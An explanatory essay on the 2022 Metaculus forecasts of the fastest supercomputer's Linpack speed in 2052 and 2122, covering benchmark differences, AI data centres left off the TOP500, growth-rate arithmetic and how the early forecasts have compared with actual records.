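# Forecasts of the world's largest computers in 2052 and 2122

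## What is being forecast and how it is measured

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day, used for problems such as weather, nuclear weapons or new materials. In October 2022 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a question, *What will be the speed (in FLOPS) of the fastest supercomputer* (2022), for five dates, the last two being 2052 and 2122. The record then was about 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the report on the wider project, quotes one forecaster whose base case for 2122 runs up to roughly 10^42, but who also gave real weight to a civilisation that can no longer run supercomputers at all. Careful answers can differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), mostly because growth compounds, so a small disagreement about the yearly rate becomes a vast one over a century. Physical limits and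 possible disasters widen the range further. Some of the spread also comes from the question's wording, because the answer depends on which test is used to measure speed and what counts as a single machine.

### Operations, prefixes and precision

The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of these a machine does each second. Engineers attach metric prefixes, so a petascale machine does 10^15 a second, an exascale machine 10^18, a zettascale machine 10^21 and a yottascale machine 10^24. The largest official prefix is quetta, 10^30, which is twelve orders of magnitude short of that base case for 2122. The current record holder is at the low end of this scale. Its designer, Lu Yutong, compared one second of its work with nearly a decade of work by 7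 billion people, each doing one calculation a second, as Ma reports in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (2026).

The amount of work in a FLOP varies, though, with the precision of the numbers, meaning how many binary digits, or bits, the computer uses to store each one. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds three or four. Simulations of physical systems usually need 64 bits because rounding errors accumulate over billions of steps. AI training can use much lower precision. Shorter numbers require less circuitry and less movement of data, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Atchley, Badia and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Future of Supercomputing*, expect that some simulation programs will work at lower precision and others will not. They see precision as the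 only point on which simulation and AI need different machines.

### One machine, four speeds

The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks supercomputers by their speed on a test called Linpack. The machine uses 64-bit arithmetic to solve a large, dense set of linear equations, meaning one in which hardly any coefficients are zero. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the speed is that number divided by the time taken.

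LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list at number one in June 2026 and was still there in November, with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS) (TOP500, 2026). The problem it solved had 37.6 million equations (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). That implies 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at the recorded speed.

LineShine's theoretical peak is higher, at 2.736 exaflops. This is the product of its 13.79 million processor cores, 1.55 billion clock ticks a second, and 128 operations per core per tick. No useful program keeps every core that busy. Linpack reaches 80% of the peak because it uses each number fetched from memory in many operations.

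Other tests give different results, some of them less favorable. The speeds below, in exaflops, come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan is the American machine that LineShine displaced from first place.

| Test | What the machine does | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | Solves dense equations in 64-bit arithmetic | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPCG | Solves sparse equations, with much traffic to memory | 0.022 | 0.017 |
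| HPL-MxP | Solves dense equations, mostly in lower precision | 7.92 | 16.7 |

The HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) benchmark solves a system of equations in which most coefficients are zero. The processors fetch a number, use it once or twice and then wait for the next. Many scientific programs behave more like this than like Linpack. LineShine runs HPCG at 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, runs it at 3.6%, which is why it is third in TOP500's *HPCG* ranking (2026) but ninth on Linpack.

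Machines score higher on the mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, than on Linpack. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the machine does most of the solving in low-precision numbers and then refines the answer to the 64-bit accuracy that Linpack requires. El Capitan scores 9.2 times its Linpack result. LineShine, which has only general-purpose processors and no dedicated low-precision accelerators, scores 3.6 times its Linpack result and drops to fourth place. Lockwood notes in *HPL MxP* that using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers roughly doubles the score for the same problem and accuracy. When 8-bit entries began to appear around November 2025, the organisers changed the rules to require 16 bits or more.

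Metaculus took its metrics from the data publisher Our World in Data, whose series *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* uses the highest Linpack score on any TOP500 list in each year. The forecasts therefore concern 64-bit Linpack speed on machines whose owners chose to enter. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) criticises the whole list for covering the five hundred machines that "happened to submit" results. The forecasters knew in 2022 that entry was voluntary, and some of them were guessing whether China would ever publish scores for its rumoured exascale machines.

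### AI data centres, and where one computer ends

Voluntary entry matters more now than it did in 2022, because most of the largest AI data centres never appear on the list. Exceptions include Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia's H100 AI chips and was seventh in June 2026. When LineShine took the lead, experts interviewed by Reuters said that the result did not give China the fastest computer for AI work, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

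Analysts count these sites in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single H100, about 10^15 16-bit FLOPS. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the sites one by one, projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene would each reach a million by the start of November. The conversion is short:

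1,000,000 H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOPS each = 10^21 FLOPS

That is zettascale, about 450 times LineShine's Linpack score. The comparison overstates the data centre's lead, because it sets a theoretical 16-bit figure against a measured 64-bit one. A rough correction can be made using CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine of Nvidia AI chips that does appear on the TOP500 and scores 24.4 times higher on the mixed-precision test than on Linpack. Dividing 10^21 by 24.4 gives about 4 × 10^19, still nearly twenty times LineShine's score. The true 64-bit figure would probably be lower, because chips fall short of their theoretical peak and many AI chips devote little silicon to 64-bit arithmetic. Even so, the holder of the official record is probably no longer the largest computer in the world.

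Such a site may not count as *one* computer. In a unified system, the processors are linked closely enough to work on one problem as a single machine. In a distributed system, processors at separate places share a problem over slower links. Atchley and colleagues define supercomputing as large-scale tightly coupled computing. They explain that when data leave a node (a small cluster of processors) and cross the network inside a machine, the network carries fewer bytes for every operation the processors can do, delays are longer, and processors lose time waiting for one another. This hardly slows a job that splits into independent pieces, but it does slow a weather simulation, because each patch of air affects its neighbours at every step. Designers are now building intermediate groups, of tens to hundreds of nodes, that can read each other's memory directly, so being unified is a matter of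 degree.

Which computer is largest depends on what counts as one computer. LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPS, and one big AI campus reaches 10^21 at lower precision. According to Ma, an official at China's industry ministry put the whole country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops (2.6 × 10^21 FLOPS) in September 2026. China's computers aren't considered a single machine, but the country's current five-year plan calls for an integrated national computing network. For 2122, some Metaculus forecasters doubted that the distinction between one computer and several would survive. They imagined small modules that join up for one large computation and separate afterwards.

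### Growth rates over decades

An annual growth factor is the number by which speed multiplies each year, so a factor of 1.53 means growth of 53% a year. The doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log (growth factor). The number of orders of magnitude gained is the number of years times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. A single Metaculus forecaster used the factors in this table for different parts of one forecast.

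| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per decade | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 2.6 years | 1.1 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.53 | 1.6 years | 1.8 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| 1.74 | 1.3 years | 2.4 | 7.2 | 24.1 |

The top and bottom rows are less than four orders of magnitude apart after thirty years and almost thirteen apart after a hundred. The hundred-year gap is more than half of the disagreement about 2122, even before accounting for physical limits or catastrophes. The formulas can also be used in reverse. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a growth factor of 3.3 a year, or about five orders of magnitude per decade.

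The choice of test matters more for a forecast about 2052 than for one about 2122. LineShine's mixed-precision score is 360 times its HPCG score, and at a growth factor of 1.53 per year, a 360-fold increase takes about fourteen years. That is nearly half the time from 2022 to 2052, but a small part of the time from 2022 to 2122.

### How a forecast expresses uncertainty

Metaculus forecasters answer a numerical question by assigning probabilities across the possible values, and readers usually see the median and the lower and upper quartiles of that distribution. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. It has a 25% chance of falling below the lower quartile and a 25% chance of falling above the upper quartile, so a shaded band between the quartiles on a chart covers only half the probability.

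A nearer-term example is Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021), which asks about the TOP500 list of June 2030. When forecasting closed in March 2025, the crowd's median was 49.9 exaflops, with quartiles of 20.1 and 113.9, and the crowd gave a 5.8% chance of more than 500. To reach even the lower quartile on time, the top score would have to grow from LineShine's in June 2026 by a factor of 1.74 a year for four years.

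One bell curve cannot express a belief such as "steady growth, unless something terrible happens", so Metaculus lets forecasters add several curves together and choose a weight for each. The limit was five curves when *New feature multi modal predictions* announced the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main curve for 2122 has its median at 10^36 and its quartiles near 10^33 and 10^39. A forecaster then adds a narrow curve around 10^18, with a weight of 20%, for a world where progress has collapsed. The median falls only to about 10^35, but the lower quartile falls to 10^30. If the forecaster raises the weight of collapse to 30%, the median barely moves, but the lower quartile drops to about 10^19 because more than a quarter of the probability is now in the collapsed world. Quartiles can therefore hide a serious possibility if its weight is under 25%.

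### Speed as power times efficiency

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so for any computer

FLOPS = watts × FLOP per joule

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and performs 52.07 billion operations per joule, which multiply to give its speed of 2.198 exaflops. Each 64-bit operation therefore uses about 19 trillionths of a joule, including overhead for memory and communication. Lower precision raises the FLOP per joule, so efficiency comparisons must use the same precision.

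The identity holds for every machine, including hypothetical ones, so it can be used to check a forecast quickly. A yottascale machine (10^24 FLOPS on Linpack) with LineShine's efficiency would draw 19 terawatts, roughly the rate at which humanity now uses energy of every kind. Anyone who expects such a machine by 2052 is therefore assuming far less energy per operation, and possibly a much larger power supply as well.

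## The 2022 Metaculus forecasts for 2052 and 2122

One forecaster in the Metaculus project put the chance of a yottascale machine by 2052 at about 75%. This forecaster was one of nearly twenty Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus recruited from the top 2% of its accuracy rankings. The Pros and a public crowd predicted the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Both groups' medians were too high for 2023 and 2025. The later forecasts can't be scored yet, but the Pros explained their reasoning, and much of it starts from how fast the record speed grew in the decade before 2022.

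### The project and its rules

The project covered thirty of Our World in Data's measures, including nuclear warheads and chickens slaughtered for meat. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy, paid for it with a grant. Metaculus and Our World in Data looked for measures that had regularly updated data and a single trend line, and for which questions about values 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead would make sense. Metaculus released the questions in three batches of ten during October 2022 and published its report on 1 February 2023.

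Forecasts came from a public tournament and from a group of Pros. The tournament was open to more than 2,000 forecasters, but an average of only 19 answered each question. The Pros answered twenty of the thirty questions, including the one on supercomputers, with at least ten Pros on each. To qualify, a Pro needed at least 75 forecasts on settled questions, at least a year of experience, forecasts on a range of subjects and a habit of explaining forecasts in writing. Metaculus (2022) announced that month that Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, had agreed to put ten identical questions to its Superforecasters so that the two could compare results.

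Metaculus reports the median forecast for the Pros. For the public, it reports a weighted forecast that counts people with better track records more heavily. The weighting seems to add little. On questions settled in 2021, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the simpler community forecast. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, so lower is better.) A track record on questions that have already closed is evidence of skill over months or a few years, but much weaker evidence of skill over thirty years. Metaculus acknowledges that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens.

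The $20,000 prize pool also followed the division between near and far dates. It rewarded accuracy for 2023 and 2025 with $8,000 each. The remaining $4,000 went to good written comments on 2032, 2052 and 2122, as prizes for what Metaculus called "cogent analysis". No prize depended on being right about 2052, though a tournament can hardly reward accuracy for a date a century away.

Under the project's usual wording, each question resolves to the earliest credible figure that Our World in Data reports for the year, regardless of later revisions. If the series ends, Metaculus may pick another credible source or void the question. Metaculus has scheduled the final resolution for 2 April 2123, so resolving the 2122 forecast also depends on someone still keeping comparable records then.

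### What the forecasters expected after 2025

Metaculus shows the group's medians and quartiles for 2052 and 2122 only in charts. The text of its report summarizes the Pros' views and includes anonymous quotations, some of which contain numbers.

The Pros thought exponential growth could well continue to 2032, perhaps a little faster because of AI-related gains in hardware and software. Their main worry was that growth would stall. One Pro added a second, much lower curve to the 2032 forecast to cover an economic crisis or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cut off the supply of semiconductors. But a real rivalry between China and the United States might also bring large sums into supercomputing in both countries, unless export restrictions and a lagging chip industry held China back.

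The summary for 2032 also gives a 20% chance of a zettascale machine on the list in 2032 and a 75% chance of yottascale within thirty years. Both figures match a single Pro's comment, which Metaculus quotes later in the report, though in the summary they read as the group's view. That Pro expected growth of about 1.5 times a year to speed up somewhat after ten years or more, and warned that the two estimates "could easily end up being very wrong". The report contains no evidence that the other Pros shared them.

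For 2052, Metaculus describes an apparent consensus that speeds would still be growing at the current rate. The Pros thought growth could be faster if AI increased the demand for computing and also helped to design better chips, factories and power supplies. One Pro who made this argument also thought a major disaster was more likely by 2052 than by 2032, and that it might slow progress or leave nobody able to run a supercomputer. This Pro added a separate low curve for that possibility, which lowered their median.

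The estimates for 2122 varied much more, but according to the summary "even the lowest ranges exceed the forecasted ceiling" for 2052. This can be true only of the interquartile ranges, because at least two Pros placed part of their 2122 forecast at or below the speeds they expected in 2052. One was allowing for a world where growth had stalled, and the other for a world that had lost its supercomputers.

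The agreement about 2052 is also weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters would be. Metaculus observed that the Pros' most common habit was to cite one another's comments and revise their own forecasts, and that the group sometimes converged. One Pro also cited a Metaculus question on when a supercomputer would first reach 10^21 FLOPS, for which 22 forecasters had a median of late 2038. Growing from 1.1 × 10^18 in 2022 to 10^21 in 2038 requires a factor of 1.53 a year, which was the average rate from 2011 to 2022. So the two groups' forecasts may agree only because both extended the same trend. Another Pro found the platform's questions about 2030 inconsistent with each other and chose not to rely on them.

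### One forecast worked through

The most detailed comment comes from a Pro who built the forecast out of growth rates. The starting point was the record in 2022, 1.1 × 10^18 FLOPS, and the calculation is

speed in a given year = 1.1 × 10^18 × (annual growth factor)^(years since 2022)

For the median, the Pro used an annual growth factor of 1.53, which multiplies the speed by about 350,000 over thirty years and gives the middle row of the table. For the upper quartile, the Pro used 1.74, the average from 1993 to 2022, which includes the faster growth of the early years. The lower quartile for the later dates corresponded to a factor of 1.3.

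| Annual growth factor | Use in the forecast | FLOPS in 2052 | FLOPS in 2122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Lower quartile | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 1.53 | Median | 4 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^36 |
| 1.74 | Upper quartile | 2 × 10^25 | 10^42 |

A yottascale machine in 2052 lies a little above this median. If the upper half of the forecast is shaped like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implies a chance of about 43% for yottascale. The Pro who gave it 75% started from nearly the same growth rate but expected it to rise. Only a small rise is needed, since an average growth factor of 1.58 a year is enough to reach 10^24 by 2052.

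The choice between 1.53 and 1.74 depended on two arguments. The Pro noted that the density of transistors on chips had grown 45-fold from 1994 to 2004, 26-fold in the next decade and 20-fold in the decade after that. Doubling every two years would give 32-fold growth per decade. Designers had made up for only part of the slowdown by building larger chips with more cores, so it made sense to the Pro that supercomputer growth had slowed too.

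The other argument concerned money. The performance that a dollar buys had improved by about 1.35 times a year, and any faster growth in the record has to come from spending more on each machine. The Pro reckoned that growth of 1.53 would need spending to rise by about 20% a year and growth of 1.74 by about 40%, and found 20% more believable. These figures look like the result of subtracting 1.35 from each growth rate, where the correct step is to divide:

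1.53 ÷ 1.35 = 1.13 and 1.74 ÷ 1.35 = 1.29

The spending increases are therefore about 13% and 29% a year. The correction makes both rates more plausible in the short run and doesn't change the Pro's preference. But by 2052 the record machine would still cost about 43 times as much as in 2022 at the slower rate, and about 2,000 times as much at the faster one. By 2122 the multiples would be roughly 270,000 and 100 billion. A forecaster may doubt that price-performance will improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for a century, but keeping the 1.74 trend to 2122 requires either much faster improvement or an economy that can afford such machines.

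Without changing these growth rates, the Pro also made an upward adjustment, worth 3 orders of magnitude in 2052 and 18 in 2122. It is unclear from the comment whether this moved the main curve upward or added a higher curve beside it. Moving the curve would raise the median for 2052 from 4 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^26 and the median for 2122 from 3 × 10^36 to about 3 × 10^54. A separate higher curve fits the rest of the comment better, because the Pro still describes the main curve by the unadjusted rates. Either way, the Pro took seriously the possibility of growth far above the historical trend, and the table shows only the part of the forecast that the growth rates explain.

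The other adjustment was a component for growth that stalls from 2052. A stall at the speeds in the table would leave the record at around 10^21 to 10^25 FLOPS in 2122. The comment doesn't include the component's weight, but if the lower quartile was near 3 × 10^29, the chance of a stall at those speeds must have been under 25%, because that whole range is below the quartile.

### Three scenarios for 2122

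Another Pro divided the 2122 forecast into three scenarios. In the base case, progress continues up to roughly 10^42 FLOPS, until physical limits or practical considerations make distributed systems a better choice than still larger unified machines. In the higher scenario, such limits either don't exist or are overcome by advances made with AI, and the Pro put "substantial probability on the very top end of the range". In the third scenario, technological regression, people survive and the economy doesn't collapse completely, but civilisation can no longer maintain and operate supercomputers. The Pro gave this a "non-trivial" probability, and didn't give percentages for any of the three scenarios.

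Growth by a factor of 1.74 a year gives almost exactly 10^42 after a hundred years. The Pro doesn't say where the figure came from, so the match may be a coincidence, but it affects how strong the figure is as evidence about physical limits. If unified machines had a limit near 10^42, the historical trend would only just reach it in 2122, so the limit would barely affect the forecast for that year. The base case is in effect the long-run trend plus a reason for growth to stop after 2122. Whether a machine of that speed is physically possible is a separate question that depends on energy and heat.

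This base case is also high compared with the other detailed forecast. The Pro who worked from growth rates put the upper quartile of the main curve at 10^42 and the median more than five orders of magnitude lower. If the record grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, it would not reach 10^42 until about 2152. Two members of the same small group, with the same data and access to each other's comments, differed by a factor of several hundred thousand in what they expected from a normal century. Most of that difference comes from disagreement over whether to measure the trend from 1993 or 2011.

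The summary for 2122 extends the idea of distributed systems to small modules that join up for one computation and then separate. Metaculus compares these to computronium, a hypothetical programmable matter that could be combined in any number, size or shape. The fastest supercomputer would then depend on what people had assembled at the time. The forecasting question has no special rule for temporary assemblies, but one would presumably count if its owners ran Linpack on all of it at once and submitted the score. If they had no reason to do so, the official record might stay far below the computing power available.

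### What the question leaves out

The regression scenario is worded carefully because Metaculus voids the question if the outcome is any worse. Under the standard rules, a date resolves as "ambiguous" if humanity has gone extinct or no longer has a developed society. Extinction here means that fewer than 5% of the previous peak population remain. A society no longer counts as developed when world output falls below $100 billion a year in 2021 prices, roughly a thousandth of its present size or less. Societies well above that threshold could still be too poor or too disrupted to run a supercomputer, and these outcomes count as very low answers.

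The same rules also exclude some futures that are not collapses. Metaculus defines humans as beings who could still reproduce with people living in 2022, so if nearly everyone had merged with machines or altered their genes too far, humanity would count as extinct and the question would be void. Metaculus accepts that a future in which human minds exist entirely in machines could be good, but excluded it for clarity. This hardly matters for most of the thirty measures, but it may matter for the largest computer, because a civilisation of minds running on computers is among the most likely to have an enormous one. The rules therefore exclude some of the highest outcomes along with the lowest.

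Readers of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed how undramatic the forecasts looked. One pointed out that the charts show only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and that many people would give more than a 25% chance to either a catastrophe or a sudden, enormous benefit by 2122. The reader was also surprised that many of the bands seemed to widen linearly. Someone replied that every question except those on population and GDP excluded extinction and extreme economic collapse, and that this "might explain some of the confidence you see, though it also might not".

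That exclusion answers only part of the complaint, because it explains why the worst futures are missing but not why the bands show so little sign of the best ones. The best ones barely show because quartiles can hide any outcome less likely than 25%. The point about straight lines applies less to supercomputers than to most of the other measures. When a band widens steadily on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between its edges grows by a constant factor every year. In the forecast from growth rates, the upper quartile is about 6,000 times the lower one for 2052 and over four trillion times for 2122.

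Another reader was disappointed that nearly all the questions excluded collapse, and felt that the result read like a promise that "the future will be awesome". This reader also criticised the lack of any discussion of environmental limits such as declining ore grades, exhausted soils and scarcer water, and doubted that economies can keep growing without using more resources. Metaculus defends the exclusion in the report's appendix on the grounds that, without it, a forecast of no deaths from terrorism in 2122 might mean either world peace or that nobody was left alive. This argument applies less well to the supercomputer question, because a very low number there could hardly be mistaken for good news.

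The population question gives some idea of how much the exclusion removes. There the forecasters suggested a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive in 2122, and 500 million is close to 5% of a plausible peak. Suppose, then, that 16% of all futures void the supercomputer question, and that a void future counts as one with no supercomputer. The median over all futures is then the point below which this share of the published forecast lies:

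(0.50 − 0.16) ÷ 0.84 = 0.40

The overall median is the published forecast's 40th percentile, and by the same calculation the overall lower quartile is about its 11th. These figures are rough, because the 16% takes no account of economic collapse and may include people who had merged with machines. They still suggest that the exclusion raises the middle of the 2122 forecast only modestly and the lower end a great deal. A forecast of what will happen, whether or not civilisation collapses, would need a much lower bottom to its range than the one Metaculus published.

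### The forecasts so far

One forum reader wanted people to forecast how much these estimates would change in five years, as a simple measure of their reliability. Another objected that this would only add more speculation, and that the estimates could be judged only by waiting. In the four years since, the record has grown much more slowly than either group expected.

Second-hand readings of the report's charts put the Pros' median forecast at 1.5 exaflops for 2023 and 4.1 for 2025, and the public forecast at 1.3 and 4.5. *Fastest supercomputer by year*, a list of past leaders, gives the actual result for 2023 as 1.194 exaflops, and TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) gives 1.809 for 2025. The table compares these figures with projections from the three growth rates, all in exaflops.

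| Year | At 1.30 a year | At 1.53 | At 1.74 | Pros' median | Public forecast | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.194 |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.809 |
| 2026 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 | – | – | 2.198 |

The public's forecast for 2023 was fairly accurate. For 2025 both groups were too high by a factor of more than two, and the Pros' median was close to the 1.53 trend. From 2022 to 2026 the record grew by a factor of only 1.19 a year. Even a forecast based on the rate of 1.3, which one Pro used as the lower quartile for the distant dates, would have been too high. A miss by a factor of 2.3 is small compared with the range of the 2052 forecasts, and without the quartiles it is impossible to tell how unlikely the groups thought such a miss was. The two misses are also hardly independent, because the same few machines account for both.

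The Pros were partly right about particular machines. They thought that Aurora or El Capitan, two American systems then under construction, might overtake Frontier in 2023, but neither did. They expected both to be running at full capacity in 2025, along with at least one comparable Chinese system. El Capitan was first on the November 2025 list, but Aurora, at 1.012 exaflops, was behind Frontier. All four exascale machines on that list were in the United States or Europe, and China's LineShine appeared seven months later. The Pros correctly doubted that American plans for a machine five to ten times as powerful as Frontier would succeed by 2025, reasoning that government projects tend to run late. No machine that powerful was on the November 2026 list either.

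Two of the technical warnings in the comments were sound. One Pro cautioned that El Capitan's target of more than 2 exaflops was probably a theoretical peak that the machine would not reach on the benchmark. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* notes that the machine's owner, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, puts its capability at 2.821 exaflops. Its Linpack score is 64% of that. Another forecaster pointed out that new systems may need months of tuning before they perform at their best. Frontier's score rose from 1.102 exaflops in 2022 to 1.353 in 2025. A forecaster who cited this warning still expected a little under 2 exaflops in 2023, but the record did not approach that speed until two years later.

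The Pros had also expected the race for AI to bring more money into supercomputers. They were right about the money, but most of it went into AI data centres whose owners don't submit Linpack scores. The 2052 question will also be settled by Linpack scores, so predicting the spending correctly does little to make their forecasts more useful.

If the slow start ended and the record again grew by a factor of 1.53 a year from LineShine's score, it would reach about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPS in 2052 instead of 4 × 10^23, a delay of about two and a half years. If growth stayed at a factor of 1.19 a year, the record would reach only 2 × 10^20 FLOPS. The November 2026 list shows no sign of a recovery yet. Its top ten machines were the same as in June, and it had 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026).

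The next table shows the average yearly growth required to reach several of the forecasts from the 2022 record and from LineShine now. The June 2030 figure is the median from the separate Metaculus question on that list, which 53 people answered.

| Forecast | Growth needed from 2022 | Growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9 exaflops in June 2030 | 1.61 | 2.18 |
| Zettascale by 2032 (one Pro: 20%) | 1.98 | 2.77 |
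| Zettascale in 2038 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| Yottascale by 2052 (one Pro: 75%) | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| 10^42 FLOPS in 2122 | 1.74 | 1.76 |

Zettascale by 2032 now looks very unlikely on Linpack, since the record would have to nearly triple every year for six years. A 75% chance of yottascale by 2052 also looks too high, because reaching yottascale would require 26 years of growth well above the 2011–2022 average, and growth in the past four years was far below it. The forecast of 10^42 for 2122 has hardly changed. Four slow years make little difference to average growth over a century, so the early results provide almost no evidence about 2122.

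## What the records of past machines can support

In reasoning about 2052, the Pros mostly extrapolate a measured growth rate. How reliable this is depends on how steady the rate has been and which machines belong in the series.

### The Linpack record since 1993

The fastest machine on the TOP500 at the end of 1993, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, ran Linpack at 124 billion operations a second. LineShine is nearly 18 million times faster, an average growth factor of 1.66 a year over thirty-three years. Most of that growth came in the first twenty years. The table uses the highest score in each year.

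| Period | FLOPS at the start | FLOPS at the end | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2013 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1.87 |
| 2013–2022 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.47 |
| 2022–2026 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.19 |

*Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) places a clear break in the second half of 2013. Earlier researchers it cites had noticed a slowdown from 2008. Some linked it to slower growth in the number of components per machine, others to the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip without overheating it.

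Growth in the leading machine's score recovered somewhat after 2018. The score rose 4.2-fold from 2014 to 2018 and 7.7-fold from 2018 to 2022. Benhari and colleagues connect the recovery with the arrival of accelerators, chips specialised for large batches of identical arithmetic. Fugaku, which held the record for part of that time, has no accelerators. Growth in the average performance of the whole list continued to slow, from 7.1-fold between 2010 and 2014 to 4.6-fold and then 3.4-fold in the next two four-year periods.

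The Pros' central rate of 1.53 depends a good deal on its starting year, 2011. Japan's K computer quadrupled the record that year, so a series that starts in 2011 leaves out the jump. Starting in 2010 raises the rate to 1.66, and starting in 2013 lowers it to 1.47.

Since 2022, growth has been by a factor of 1.19 a year, against the Pros' 1.53. This is the slowest growth over any four years since the list began. Turnover has also dropped, from the 45 new systems that The Next Platform counted in November 2025 to 27 in November 2026. Benhari and colleagues found that a system used to stay on the list for 1.4 years on average, which implies about 180 replacements every six months. At 27 replacements every six months, the average stay would be more than nine years.

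Part of this may reflect who submits scores. China had 228 systems on the list in November 2019 and has 18 now, and Benhari and colleagues describe the list as fairly exhaustive at first but less so over the past decade. The list's total performance still grew in the first half of 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), but LineShine alone supplied well over half of that increase. One owner's decision to publish can therefore change the total a lot. The recent slowdown in the record is some mixture of slower building and less disclosure.

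### The faster growth of AI machines

The AI data centres missing from the TOP500 have grown much faster. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems that ran between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems that stood on one continuous campus and had at least 1% of the leading AI machine's performance at the time. They fitted growth rates to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up.

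Theoretical 16-bit performance in that group grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power demand by a factor of 2.0. The leader in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus site, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware, and needed about 300 megawatts of power. If the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips, perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations a second, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

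The statistical uncertainty looks small, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7 for the growth factor. Coverage is a bigger worry, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data include only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They also left 2017 and 2018 out of the fit because they had too few data from those years, although several machines from that period were well above the later trend. They think a longer series would probably show slower growth in the number of chips per machine.

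Epoch AI's later measurements come from tracking individual sites and chip sales. In June 2026 it found that the record for capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months, based on less than two years of data and nine record-setting dates. In September it found that the power of the largest site, counting only computing equipment, had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By November the largest site was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

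The October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers the whole industry. Since 2024, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months, or grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, the yearly factor was about six. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

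| What doubles | Period measured | Doubling time | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Capacity of the largest site | 2024–2026 | 7 months | 3.3 |
| Power of the largest site | 2024–2026 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Capacity of chips sold per quarter | 2024–2026 | 9 months | 2.5 |

The largest site has been growing faster than the industry that supplies it, and it can do so only by taking a rising share of all chips. If it held 1% of the world's capacity today, to take an illustrative figure, it would hold 100% in about seventeen years at these rates. Its seven-month doubling therefore has to slow to the industry's pace well before 2052.

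The sites now planned suggest slower growth than a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the largest site in July 2026 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion site at the start of 2028. This is growth of about 2.2 times a year, while doubling every seven months would give 6.5 million by the start of 2028. Companies may still announce larger sites for 2028, so this comparison probably understates future growth.

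### More chips, better chips and more power

Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in a leading machine rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, as did the performance of each chip, which together account for the overall factor of 2.5. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16 bits. The researchers attribute the difference to the leading machines' use of the best chips available rather than average ones. That advantage can't keep growing forever, because a machine already full of the newest chips has nothing better to switch to.

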